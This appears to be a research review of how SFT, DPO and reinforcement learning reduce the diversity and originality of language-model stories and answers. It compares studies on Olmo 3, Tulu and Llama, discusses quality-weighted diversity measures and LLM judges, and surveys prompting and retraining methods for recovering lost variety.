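In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured how chat format affects the variety of stories. They compared five base models with their tuned versions, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each tuned model the base model's prompt, which introduced the text with "The story is as follows:", and separately a chat message with the instruction "Write a story". With the base model's prompt, all five tuned models still wrote less varied stories than their base models. The chat format reduced variety further on almost every measure, so it accounts for some, but not all, of the usual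 gap between base and chat models.

Because their base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, Peeperkorn and colleagues started every story with the first 20 tokens of one written by a person, and gave all the models the same openings. This kept the base models on task, but the 50 stories for each prompt had 50 different openings, so some of the measured variety came from the human writers.

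Temperature seems to have a fairly small effect in the Olmo 3 study. Karouzos and colleagues found that sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.6, instead of with its recommended settings, lowered its embedding diversity by about 11% on average. This made the loss from tuning look slightly smaller.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, contested values and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each version answered every prompt 16 times.

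The versions come from three training routes. Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same kinds of training, but its SFT examples came from a wider mix of sources, including several GPT models, and its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

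The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between answers, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column shows the effect of preference tuning. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a verification function instead of a reward model. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished Think model would find a 62-point loss and might attribute it to preference tuning, which accounts for just four of those points.

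However, percentage points make the effects of later stages look smaller, because earlier stages have more variety to remove. If SFT and DPO each halved the remaining variety, the table would show −50 for SFT and −25 for DPO. DPO removed about 11% of the variety left after SFT in Think (4 of 38 points) and 37% in Instruct (23 of 62).

The −38 for Instruct also needs careful interpretation, because the developers started its SFT from the copy of Think saved after Think's own SFT, not from the base model. That copy had only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the Instruct examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 of the 24 points regained.

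This makes it hard to say what caused the difference between the two routes. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Instruct recovered some variety because its examples came from more sources, but they acknowledge that retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own. They attribute Instruct's larger loss during DPO to its having more variety left to lose. That is plausible, but Instruct's DPO data also differed in that it included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the base model on each set of SFT examples and then use the same DPO pairs for both.

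### Most of the loss in stories came during SFT

Only one of the 15 tasks is creative writing, so the averages are a poor guide to originality. On stories, the two routes look much more alike:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

DPO removed less than a fifth of the variety that remained in either model's stories. Instruct's largest losses of variety during DPO were on other tasks, such as summarising news articles (53 points on one dataset) and reasoning about code (63 points). DPO increased the variety of Instruct's answers to one set of mathematics problems by 21 points.

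The SFT figure for stories may still overstate the loss of good ideas. Irrelevant or broken text raises the base model's diversity score. SFT is the first stage that trains the model to follow the prompt, so most of the drop in diversity from removing such text would appear in the SFT column.

The RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's variety on stories, but their training probably left the stories almost unchanged. It included no reward for creative writing, and an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety on the kind of task it rewards. It reduced Instruct's variety by 37 points on the same mathematics problems where DPO had added variety.

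### Removing the reasoning

The long reasoning that Think writes before it answers could be narrowing its answers. If the model usually reaches the same plan, its final answers will be similar even if it could have answered in many ways.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that Think answered without reasoning first. On the 12 tasks other than summarising, the mean embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. On stories alone, removing the reasoning raised it from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540.

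They conclude that removing the reasoning does not recover diversity, but their results for summaries do not fit this. Without the reasoning, the distance on Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. The share of Think's summaries that an LLM judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for news. Much of the extra variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

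The test is also somewhat artificial, because skipping the reasoning puts Think in a situation unlike its training. But Instruct, which does not write out its reasoning, ends up about as narrow as Think. Together, these results are good evidence that the reasoning is not what makes the stories alike.

### Evidence against preference tuning

Peeperkorn and colleagues reached a different conclusion about stories when they compared the training stages of OLMo and OLMo 2. They sampled 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts at a temperature of 1. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, with the steepest drop at DPO, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had little effect.

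That finding rests mainly on two measures that compare a model's stories with human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories. Mauve measures how closely the two sets match, so it reflects both quality and variety. A model's recall could fall because its style became less like human writing, even if its stories stayed as varied as before. But across the five pairs of models, the tuned models' stories were more likely than the base models' to fall within the region covered by human stories. This suggests the tuned models were writing within a smaller part of the human range.

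*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of OLMo 2 that controlled for length, also found a loss of diversity at DPO. It sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts after every training stage, and based its diversity measure on the probability a language model assigns to each answer when given the earlier ones. Diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning. All three drops were statistically significant in comparisons specified in advance. Many of the prompts were ordinary requests rather than story ideas, which may be why reinforcement learning had a clearer effect here than in the stories.

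Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known earlier evidence in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then applied RLHF to the resulting SFT model. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but contradicted each other about as often. Since RLHF started from that same SFT model, SFT cannot explain the difference in variety.

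In theory, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety. The theory describes the result of ideal training, which their runs may not have reached.

Kirk and colleagues showed that the SFT model's outputs were more varied than the RLHF model's. They did not include the base model in their comparison, so their study does not show whether SFT preserved the base model's variety. Slocum and colleagues nonetheless cite it, along with another study, in slides for their own paper to support the claim that SFT does not reduce diversity.

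*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of preference tuning, all starting from the same SFT model based on LLaMA 7B. RLHF, DPO and KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, all reduced embedding diversity. ORPO did not, possibly because it combines preference tuning with continued training on example answers. The differences nearly disappeared when Janiak and colleagues averaged the embedding score with two other diversity measures. The preference data also included safety examples that were absent from the SFT data, so the comparison with the SFT model changed both the method and the data.

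### Why the studies disagree

The two studies of stories may disagree partly because they measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed from one another. The steep drop at DPO appeared in measures that pooled stories from all the prompts and compared them with human writing. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that the measure matters, because SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of complete outputs.

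The human openings could also have made SFT's effect look smaller. They kept the base models from drifting off task, so SFT had less irrelevant text to remove. They may also have hidden some of the narrowing SFT caused, since even a model that always used the same plot would have had to continue 50 different openings.

The breadth of the SFT data could explain more of the disagreement. If two models wrote all the examples, the new model will learn a mixture of two styles, which leaves little variety for preference tuning to remove. If thousands of people wrote them, the model can keep more variety, but may lose it later when preference tuning favours some styles over others.

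The results for LLaMA 7B fit this explanation fairly well. The SFT data for the summarising task had about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, presumably by a great many writers, and RLHF greatly reduced the variety of the outputs. Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions, whose SFT examples came from a single model, text-davinci-003. For these models, RLHF made no meaningful difference to diversity. The researchers suspected that their metrics didn't work well on longer answers, which is possible, but the result is also what one would expect if imitating a single model had already removed most of the variety.

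This explanation is harder to apply to the older OLMo models because Peeperkorn and colleagues did not test different SFT data. Those models may have started DPO with more variety than Think did, but the study does not show that the breadth of the examples was the reason.

A controlled experiment supports the more general point that narrow data can narrow outputs with any of these methods. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The training always favoured the same side, and SFT, DPO and RLHF all pushed the models towards it, even on topics outside the training data. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. The experiment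 shows that SFT can remove variety without any preference data, but because the models were choosing between two opinions, it does not show how quickly stories would narrow.

SFT and preference tuning are also harder to separate than they appear in the tables, because many SFT examples come from preference-tuned models. If preference tuning taught GPT-4 to call every fictional doctor Amelia, a new model trained on GPT-4's stories would learn the same habit during SFT. A stage-by-stage comparison would then attribute the lost variety to SFT, even though GPT-4's preference tuning caused it.

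Researchers could test whether SFT itself narrows outputs by training one copy of a base model on answers written by many people and another on a preference-tuned model's answers to the same prompts. If only the second copy lost much of its variety, the cause would be the tuned model's answers rather than SFT itself. Training both copies on the same DPO pairs would then show how much more variety preference tuning removes from the first copy, which has not already learned from a preference-tuned model's answers.

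## Does the loss remain once quality is taken into account?

Some of a base model's variety comes from irrelevant or broken text, which readers don't miss when training removes it. On tasks with checkable answers, removing errors accounts for anywhere from under a fifth to more than nine-tenths of the lost variety. Stories have no correct answers, so researchers have weighed variety against quality scores from a language model, and the result depends on how much weight they give quality.

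### Weighting variety by quality

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is worth little unless the outputs are also good. They propose a measure called effective semantic diversity. For two stories that a model wrote for the same prompt, it is

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the average over many pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues also combined newness with quality, using a harmonic mean, but they scored one text at a time.

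Suppose every story by a base model has a quality of 0.3, and any two of them are 0.9 apart. Each pair scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.081. If the tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.9 and are 0.3 apart, each pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.243. The tuned model gets three times the base model's score, although its stories are only a third as far apart.

Shypula and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each in a small version (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a large one (70 billion). They compared each base model with versions tuned by Meta and versions tuned with the public Tulu recipes, including Tulu models saved after SFT and after DPO. The models answered 100 story prompts and 108 programming prompts, with 32 samples per prompt and three prompt formats. GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality of the stories and the similarity of 32 random pairs per prompt.

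On stories, the preference-tuned models were far less varied than the base models when quality was ignored (d = −4.58), but scored higher on the quality-weighted measure (d = 1.53). d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is calculated from the models' average scores rather than from individual stories, so values this large are less striking here than they would be in a study of people.

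### Most of the gain came from SFT

The scores for individual models are more informative. This table shows Llama 3.1's scores at each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe, averaged over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Quality | Diversity before weighting | Quality-weighted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.093 |
| 8B after SFT | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.194 |
| 8B after DPO | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.192 |
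| 8B after reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.188 |
| 70B base | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.153 |
| 70B after SFT | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.194 |
| 70B after DPO | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.185 |
| 70B after reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.181 |

SFT doubled the small model's quality-weighted score and raised the large model's by about a quarter. DPO then roughly halved the variety of the stories while raising their quality by about half, and the two changes almost cancelled out. Across all four base models, the Tulu versions' average score is 0.169 both after SFT and after DPO.

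This conflicts with the paper's summary, in which preference-tuned models score well above SFT models on the quality-weighted measure (d = 1.54). It is unclear why the two sets of figures disagree. If the individual scores are right, the quality gained in preference tuning roughly offset the variety lost, and the models already had their advantage over the base model after SFT.

Meta's own tuned models had lower quality-weighted scores than their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons, mainly because the judge gave their stories low ratings. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.29 for quality, below even its base model, while the Tulu version after DPO averaged 0.88. Crowd workers in the poetry contest saw no such gap between the 70-billion-parameter versions of the two recipes, so the low scores may reflect how the models were prompted more than how well they write.

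### Programs that run

Shypula and colleagues could measure the quality of programs without a judge. Their prompts describe only the input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and any function that accepts it is acceptable. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every test input, even if their code differs.

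Preference-tuned models again scored higher than base models on the combined measure (d = 1.29). But among valid programs only, their outputs were more alike than those of SFT models (d = −1.31). Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference tuning makes good outputs more alike, but produces enough extra good outputs to compensate.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The formula for programs, as printed in the main text, counts a working program and a broken one as different programs. The published scores suggest the study did count them this way. With the simplest prompt, only 12% of the small Llama 3.1 base model's programs worked, yet the model scored 0.16, which would be impossible if both programs in a pair had to work.

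A model can therefore raise its score by writing more programs that run, even if they all do the same thing. If 12% of programs work, about 21% of pairs contain one that works and one that doesn't. If 37% work, as for the same model after Tulu's DPO stage, about 47% of pairs do. The comparison restricted to valid programs avoids this problem but leaves out the base models.

### The loss among correct answers

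Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison with a base model, using Olmo 3 and six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then measured it again using only the correct ones. Suppose tuning lowers the distance from 0.35 to 0.15 among all answers, and from 0.30 to 0.20 among correct answers. The first drop is 0.20 and the second is 0.10, so half of the loss remains when only correct answers are counted.

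| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The objection is therefore mostly right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about IFEval. One likely reason is that IFEval leaves more freedom. It checks whether an answer obeys explicit rules about its format, so two correct answers can differ in everything the rules don't mention, whereas all correct answers to a programming problem must do the same job. Stories are more like IFEval, which is some reason to expect that much of the variety they lost was not error, but this is only an analogy.

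The percentages may be somewhat too low. Distance can be measured only when a model gives at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the base model's figures leave out many of the harder prompts. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison misses some of the base model's variety. The embeddings also come from a model for ordinary text, which may overlook differences between programs. A separate measure of program structure suggests that the tuned model's correct programs were quite alike, but Karouzos and colleagues give the tuned model's score on HumanEval alongside the base model's score on MBPP, which is a different set of problems.

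Variety among correct answers can be useful even when there is only one right result. A common way to improve accuracy on mathematics is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On a set of algebra problems, two versions of Olmo 3 were each right about 49% of the time, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the more varied version's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. This compares only one pair of models, and one was the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, so the difference may have other causes.

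### Who decides which stories are good?

Karouzos and colleagues could not split the loss this way for stories. Instead, they report that an LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. They treat these results as background because LLM judges have known limitations in evaluating creative work.

An obvious objection to any quality-weighted result is that the judge may give unusual stories low marks. This is quite possible under Shypula and colleagues' creative writing rubric, because originality is only one of the six qualities for which GPT-4.1 mini gives up to ten points each. The other five are readability, relevance to the prompt, use of narrative elements, control of spelling and structure, and a logical plot with a conflict, a crisis and a resolution.

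An original story with little plot might get 9 for originality, 3 for plot and 8 on each of the other four criteria, or 44 points out of 60. A conventional story with 4 for originality, 9 for plot and the same scores on the other criteria would get 45. A judge could recognise the first story's originality and still rate it lower overall.

Because the formula multiplies the two quality scores, modest deductions have a large effect. If a judge marks each of two unusual stories down from 0.8 to 0.6, the product of their scores falls from 0.64 to 0.36. The stories would then have to be 78% further apart to keep the same quality-weighted score.

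Shypula and colleagues do not report checking the judge against human readers, and they warn that models may learn to exploit what such judges reward. LLM judges may also favour the style of tuned models, as discussed earlier. People may judge base models less one-sidedly than the 97% figure suggests, since they preferred the base model in one of the four poem comparisons, though with much shorter texts.

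The judge's scores are still somewhat useful. The small Llama model's quality score of 0.33 probably reflects many texts that no reader would accept as a story, but the score doesn't separate these failures from stories that are merely strange. Human readers could remove only the failures before researchers compare variety, without rating the stories that remain.

### How the weighting changes the ranking

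Quality has to be given some weight, but no standard definition of creativity specifies how much. In the first example, the base model's stories had a quality of 0.3 and were 0.9 apart, while the tuned model's had a quality of 0.9 and were 0.3 apart. The tuned model scored higher, 0.243 to 0.081, because the formula multiplies by quality twice. If it multiplied by quality only once, both models would score 0.27. If it gave quality any less weight than that, the base model would score higher.

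The SFT and DPO versions of Tulu tie when quality counts twice. Because the DPO versions have higher quality, the SFT versions would probably score higher if quality counted only once.

A threshold is the main alternative to a weight. In a smaller experiment with ten brainstorming prompts, Shypula and colleagues also tried a rule that gives a pair full credit if its quality and diversity scores are both above 0.5, and none otherwise. Compared with SFT models, preference-tuned models scored slightly higher with the weights (d = 0.15) and almost the same with the threshold (d = −0.02). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study found no clear effect of preference tuning on the variety of good ideas.

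The ranking can also depend on where the threshold is set. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training the chat model Qwen3-8B to be more creative. Two of them, DARLING and DGRPO, reward answers for being good, different from one another, and different from what the original model would say. Each trained model gave 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The researchers discarded answers that were worse than the original model's average or too similar to its answers, then counted the distinct ideas among the rest.

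| Measure | DARLING | DGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 100 | 88.4 | 77.3 |
| Distinct ideas per prompt, all answers | 28.1 | 33.4 |
| Distinct ideas per prompt, after the fixed thresholds | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Combined score over all thresholds | 639 | 658 |

DGRPO produced more ideas, but most of them failed the thresholds, so DARLING had more than twice as many left. The last row adds up the counts at every combination of thresholds, and there DGRPO is narrowly ahead. Its lead is too small to mean much, but DARLING no longer has a twofold advantage. Albalak and colleagues include this combined score because the best threshold depends on the application. Some people want rare outliers, while others need every answer to meet a high standard.

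Both models had already been through post-training, so the table does not show what tuning does to a base model. But a base model likewise has more variety and lower quality than its tuned version, so a study that reports the result at only one threshold could favour either of them.

### One good answer or one brilliant one

Variety is useful only to someone who needs more than one sample. A person who can read fifty answers and keep one has reason to prefer a model that usually fails but occasionally produces a superb answer.

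Suppose 5% of Model A's ideas are brilliant, with a quality of 1, and the rest are useless, with a quality of 0.1. Model B's ideas always have a quality of 0.7. If we need only one answer, B is the better choice, because A's average quality is only 0.145. In fifty answers, however, A has a 92% chance of producing at least one brilliant idea, while B will never produce one.

Effective semantic diversity would not reveal A's advantage, because it averages over pairs of ideas, and a pair scores well only if both ideas are good. Even if A's ideas were all completely unrelated, its average score would be 0.145 × 0.145, or about 0.02. B would beat that with ideas only 0.05 apart, which might be little more than fifty wordings of the same thought. The measure suits a teacher who wants thirty different essays, or a company that plans to use most of the outputs as training data. A novelist looking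 for one remarkable premise would do better to count the distinct ideas above a very high quality threshold.

Olmo 3 shows a milder version of this reversal on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model solved 87.7% of the problems with one attempt at each, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct wrote at least one correct program for 98.2% of the problems, and Think did so for 95.7%.

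Programmers can run tests to find the correct program among the 16, but a novelist with fifty premises has to read them. Using an LLM judge instead would bring back the earlier problem, because the judge might discard the best premise for being too strange.

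## Is the originality lost, or only absent by default?

A novelist who asks a tuned model for fifty premises may get fifty versions of the same one. The model may have lost the ability to produce others, or it may still produce them when prompted differently. Studies of diversity suggest that changing the prompt recovers a good part of the diversity that tuning removed, but seldom all of it. There is much less evidence on whether it also recovers originality.

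### A changed default or a lost ability

Dierking and colleagues, who trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, distinguish a model's default from its steerability. The default is how the model answers when the prompt doesn't request a particular kind of answer, and steerability is how well it gives a different kind when told to. Training can change the default without reducing steerability.

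If tuning has changed only the default, some prompt should restore the base model's level of originality without further training. If the model has lost an ability, even prompts that describe exactly what the user wants should fail. A failed prompt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt might exist. Further training cannot settle the question alone, since a model that improves may have learned something new.

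The formula for ideal preference tuning gives some reason to think that originality is only absent by default. Under the formula, tuning never reduces an answer's probability to zero. But if an unusual use for a brick earns one point less reward than the favourite, tuning with β = 0.1 divides its odds relative to the favourite by about 22,000, so repeating the prompt would be unlikely to produce it. A different prompt changes the rewards. If the user asks what a painter could do with a brick, grinding it into pigment may become the favourite.

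### One random number or ten

Random numbers are a simple test case because the right behaviour is known exactly. West and Potts asked the base Llama 3.1 model and four tuned versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, a number people also tend to pick, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly. Among the tuned models, the one trained with SFT alone came closest to an even spread.

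West and Potts then asked the models for ten random numbers in one reply. They measured unevenness with the chi-squared statistic, which is zero when every number appears equally often and rises as the frequencies diverge. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the fully trained Tulu model scored 18.3 and the base model 29.2. The other two Tulu versions also scored lower than the base model, but Llama-Instruct did not. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the base model scored 13.9 and the tuned models scored between 52 and 129.

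So the larger Tulu models could produce the other numbers, and their preference for 7 was partly a default. But they were still not good random number generators. The most common result for every tuned model was a list with no repeats, whereas truly random lists of ten contain about three repeats on average, and only about one in 650 has none. People also avoid repeats when they try to be random. A list without repeats leaves out only one of the eleven numbers, so the totals are fairly even regardless of the model's preferences. Such a list is also predictable, because after nine different numbers only two remain.

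Llama-Instruct's predictability made it lose more often than the base model at rock paper scissors, even though its prompt included the earlier rounds. West and Potts had the models play ten-round games against a program that used the probability of each move to choose the best reply. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of its rounds, while Llama-Instruct lost 67%.

### Lists and separate samples in the Alternative Uses Task

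The same difference affects the AUT. Suppose a tuned model suggests pigment every time someone asks for one unusual use of a brick. Ten separate requests then produce one idea, while a single request for ten uses produces pigment and nine others. Ten requests for ten uses might produce the same list each time, so the hundred answers would contain only ten ideas.

Separate samples show what different users will get by default, while a list shows what the model can produce when the task discourages repetition. The format can also affect originality scores, because a model that has already listed its most likely answer has to give less likely ones. Comparing a tuned model's list with separate samples from its base model would therefore confound the effects of training and format. Researchers should test both models in both formats, and report the variety within lists separately from the variety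 between them.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, developed a form of list prompting called verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. It can also limit the jokes to those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. They reason that tuning makes the most typical reply to a prompt dominate, and that this reply is a familiar joke when the prompt requests one joke but a varied set when it requests several with their probabilities.

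They found some support for this by asking models to name a US state. When asked directly, models kept giving answers like California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed the states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. The model still had information about the wider distribution, although its direct answers hardly reflected it.

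Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 at different stages of its training, using mean embedding distance expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. With a direct prompt, the tuned model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the score after DPO to about 30%, which they describe as retaining 66.8% of the base model's diversity. It recovered about 56% of the diversity that tuning had removed.

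Human raters also noticed the difference when they compared pairs of outputs from several tuned models on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers per question from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Those questions have fixed sets of answers, so the result is weak evidence about poems, where the probabilities did seem to help. Both studies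 found gains in diversity, but neither tested whether people found any single poem or story more original.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that prompting fell short across two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an LLM judge labelled eight features of each story, such as its genre, its location and the main character's name. The diversity score was the average entropy of the labels, which is zero if every story has the same label and highest if all labels are equally common.

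The tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models whether they were prompted directly, told to brainstorm ideas first, or asked for several different stories in one conversation, though the last of these helped most. The gap also tended to grow with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger tuned models wrote less varied ones.

These results fit those for Tulu, where verbalized sampling also produced much less variety than the base model. They do not prove that the rest of the base model's variety is lost, since some of it is irrelevant or broken text that a good prompt would not be expected to restore.

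### Personas and written primers

Varying the prompt can also vary the answers. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon and colleagues generated descriptions of imaginary people and kept those that were far apart in embedding space. They then asked the tuned model Gemma 4 31B to answer as each person. On the AUT, this increased diversity by 78.8% and originality by 26.1% compared with giving the model only the task, and 98.5% of the answers remained valid. An embedding model and the LLM judge discussed earlier scored the answers.

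Albalak and colleagues trained a second model to write a short text, or primer, that is added to the prompt before the main model answers. They rewarded primers that led to good, varied answers unlike the usual ones, and did not change the answering model's weights. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, 64 attempts per prompt gave 22.8 ideas that were good, new for that model and distinct from each other. DARLING and DGRPO, the direct training methods compared earlier, gave 16.4 and 7.6. With primers, four commercial models not used in the training gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers as they did without them.

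Neither method changed the answering model, so both show that it could give more varied answers than it did by default. But some of the new material may have come from the prompt. A persona who repairs boats makes "ballast" a likely use for a brick, and a primer can hint at ideas even more directly. Neither comparison included a base model, so they don't show whether the gains make up for what tuning removed.

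### When instructions stop working

Prompts can only help if the model can still act on them. Dierking and colleagues told each model to answer by a stated principle, such as putting individual choice first. At first, the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had already been through OpenAI's post-training, followed instructions for either side. As one-sided training continued, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever principle the prompt stated. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF.

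A model might fail in this way because it cannot identify which answer fits the instruction, or because it can but still does not produce that answer. Dierking and colleagues tested this by showing the model both answers and asking which one expressed the requested view. On most questions where steering failed, the model failed this test too. Training the models only to recognise the matching answer restored much of their steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

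The loss was real at the time of testing, but practice on a related task reversed much of it. It also depended on the test. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too.

Ordinary post-training does not push every answer towards one side of a single value, so it may do less damage. The experiment also used written instructions and dealt with opinions. A search found no direct test of whether tuning makes models respond less to examples in the prompt, such as a few unusual uses for a brick. Researchers could easily adapt the recognition test to originality by checking whether a tuned model can pick the more original of two stories even when it would only write the less original one itself.

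### Amplifying existing weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues made tuned models' AUT answers more original by amplifying some of the models' weights. If the ratings are roughly normal, the average gain of 0.36 standard deviations means an altered model's answer would be rated more original than an unaltered model's about 60% of the time.

This is among the better evidence on originality because people judged the answers. Across the study's two methods and two tasks, 720 raters scored answers without knowing which version of a model had written them. The rise in originality was statistically significant in four of the six models. In the second task, which asked for game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 standard deviations. However, the study sampled only 20 answers per task from each version of a model, so a few striking answers could strongly affect the results.

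A method can improve originality without doing much for diversity, or vice versa. Amplifying weights reduced the average similarity between a model's AUT answers by only 2.4%. Activation steering, the other method, reduced it by 6.6% but did not reliably increase originality.

The weight method used no creative examples, so it could not have taught the models particular ideas and must have drawn on something they already contained. But the study included no base models, so we don't know whether the altered models are more or less original than their base versions. The change also made the AUT answers less useful and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about three percentage points.

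### Retraining with the base model's ideas

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used base models as a source of variety. They generated text with a base model and its tuned version, taking words from the base model where many continuations were plausible and from the tuned model elsewhere. They marked the base model's stretches with special tokens and trained the tuned model on the result. After this training, the tuned model inserts the markers itself, so it no longer needs the base model.

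For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean embedding distance between stories rose from 0.31 to 0.46. Three students with backgrounds in language technology also compared the old and new models on 50 prompts, reading five short stories from each model side by side. They judged the new model more creative in 70.3% of comparisons but more diverse in only 57.4%. The diversity result was not statistically significant, although diversity had improved on the automatic measures. The students did not agree about quality, and an LLM judge found the new stories less relevant to the prompt. Sahu and colleagues did not report the base model's scores.

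Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, did report them. In one of their examples, a tuned Qwen3 model invented a monster for an underground world ten times, and each time it described a translucent child spirit. To bring back other ideas, they had the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. They discarded unsafe and poor answers, then paired answers of similar quality and marked the one less like the rest as preferred. They then trained the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

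The table compares their results with those of verbalized sampling. The scores for the three retrained models are the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench, while the Tulu scores are embedding distances for poems.

| Model and method | Base | Tuned | Recovered | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO, verbalized sampling | 45.4% | 10.8% | 30.3% | 56% |
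| Qwen3 4B, retraining | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo 3 7B, retraining | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retraining | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 | 62% |

No model regained the diversity of its base model, but the retrained models followed instructions far better than their base models. Asking the tuned models for diverse answers worked much less well than retraining them. Ordinary DPO on pairs chosen for quality alone did not increase diversity in any of the three models, and it reduced diversity in Llama. The same algorithm can therefore make a model's answers more or less diverse, depending on which answers are marked as preferred in the training data.

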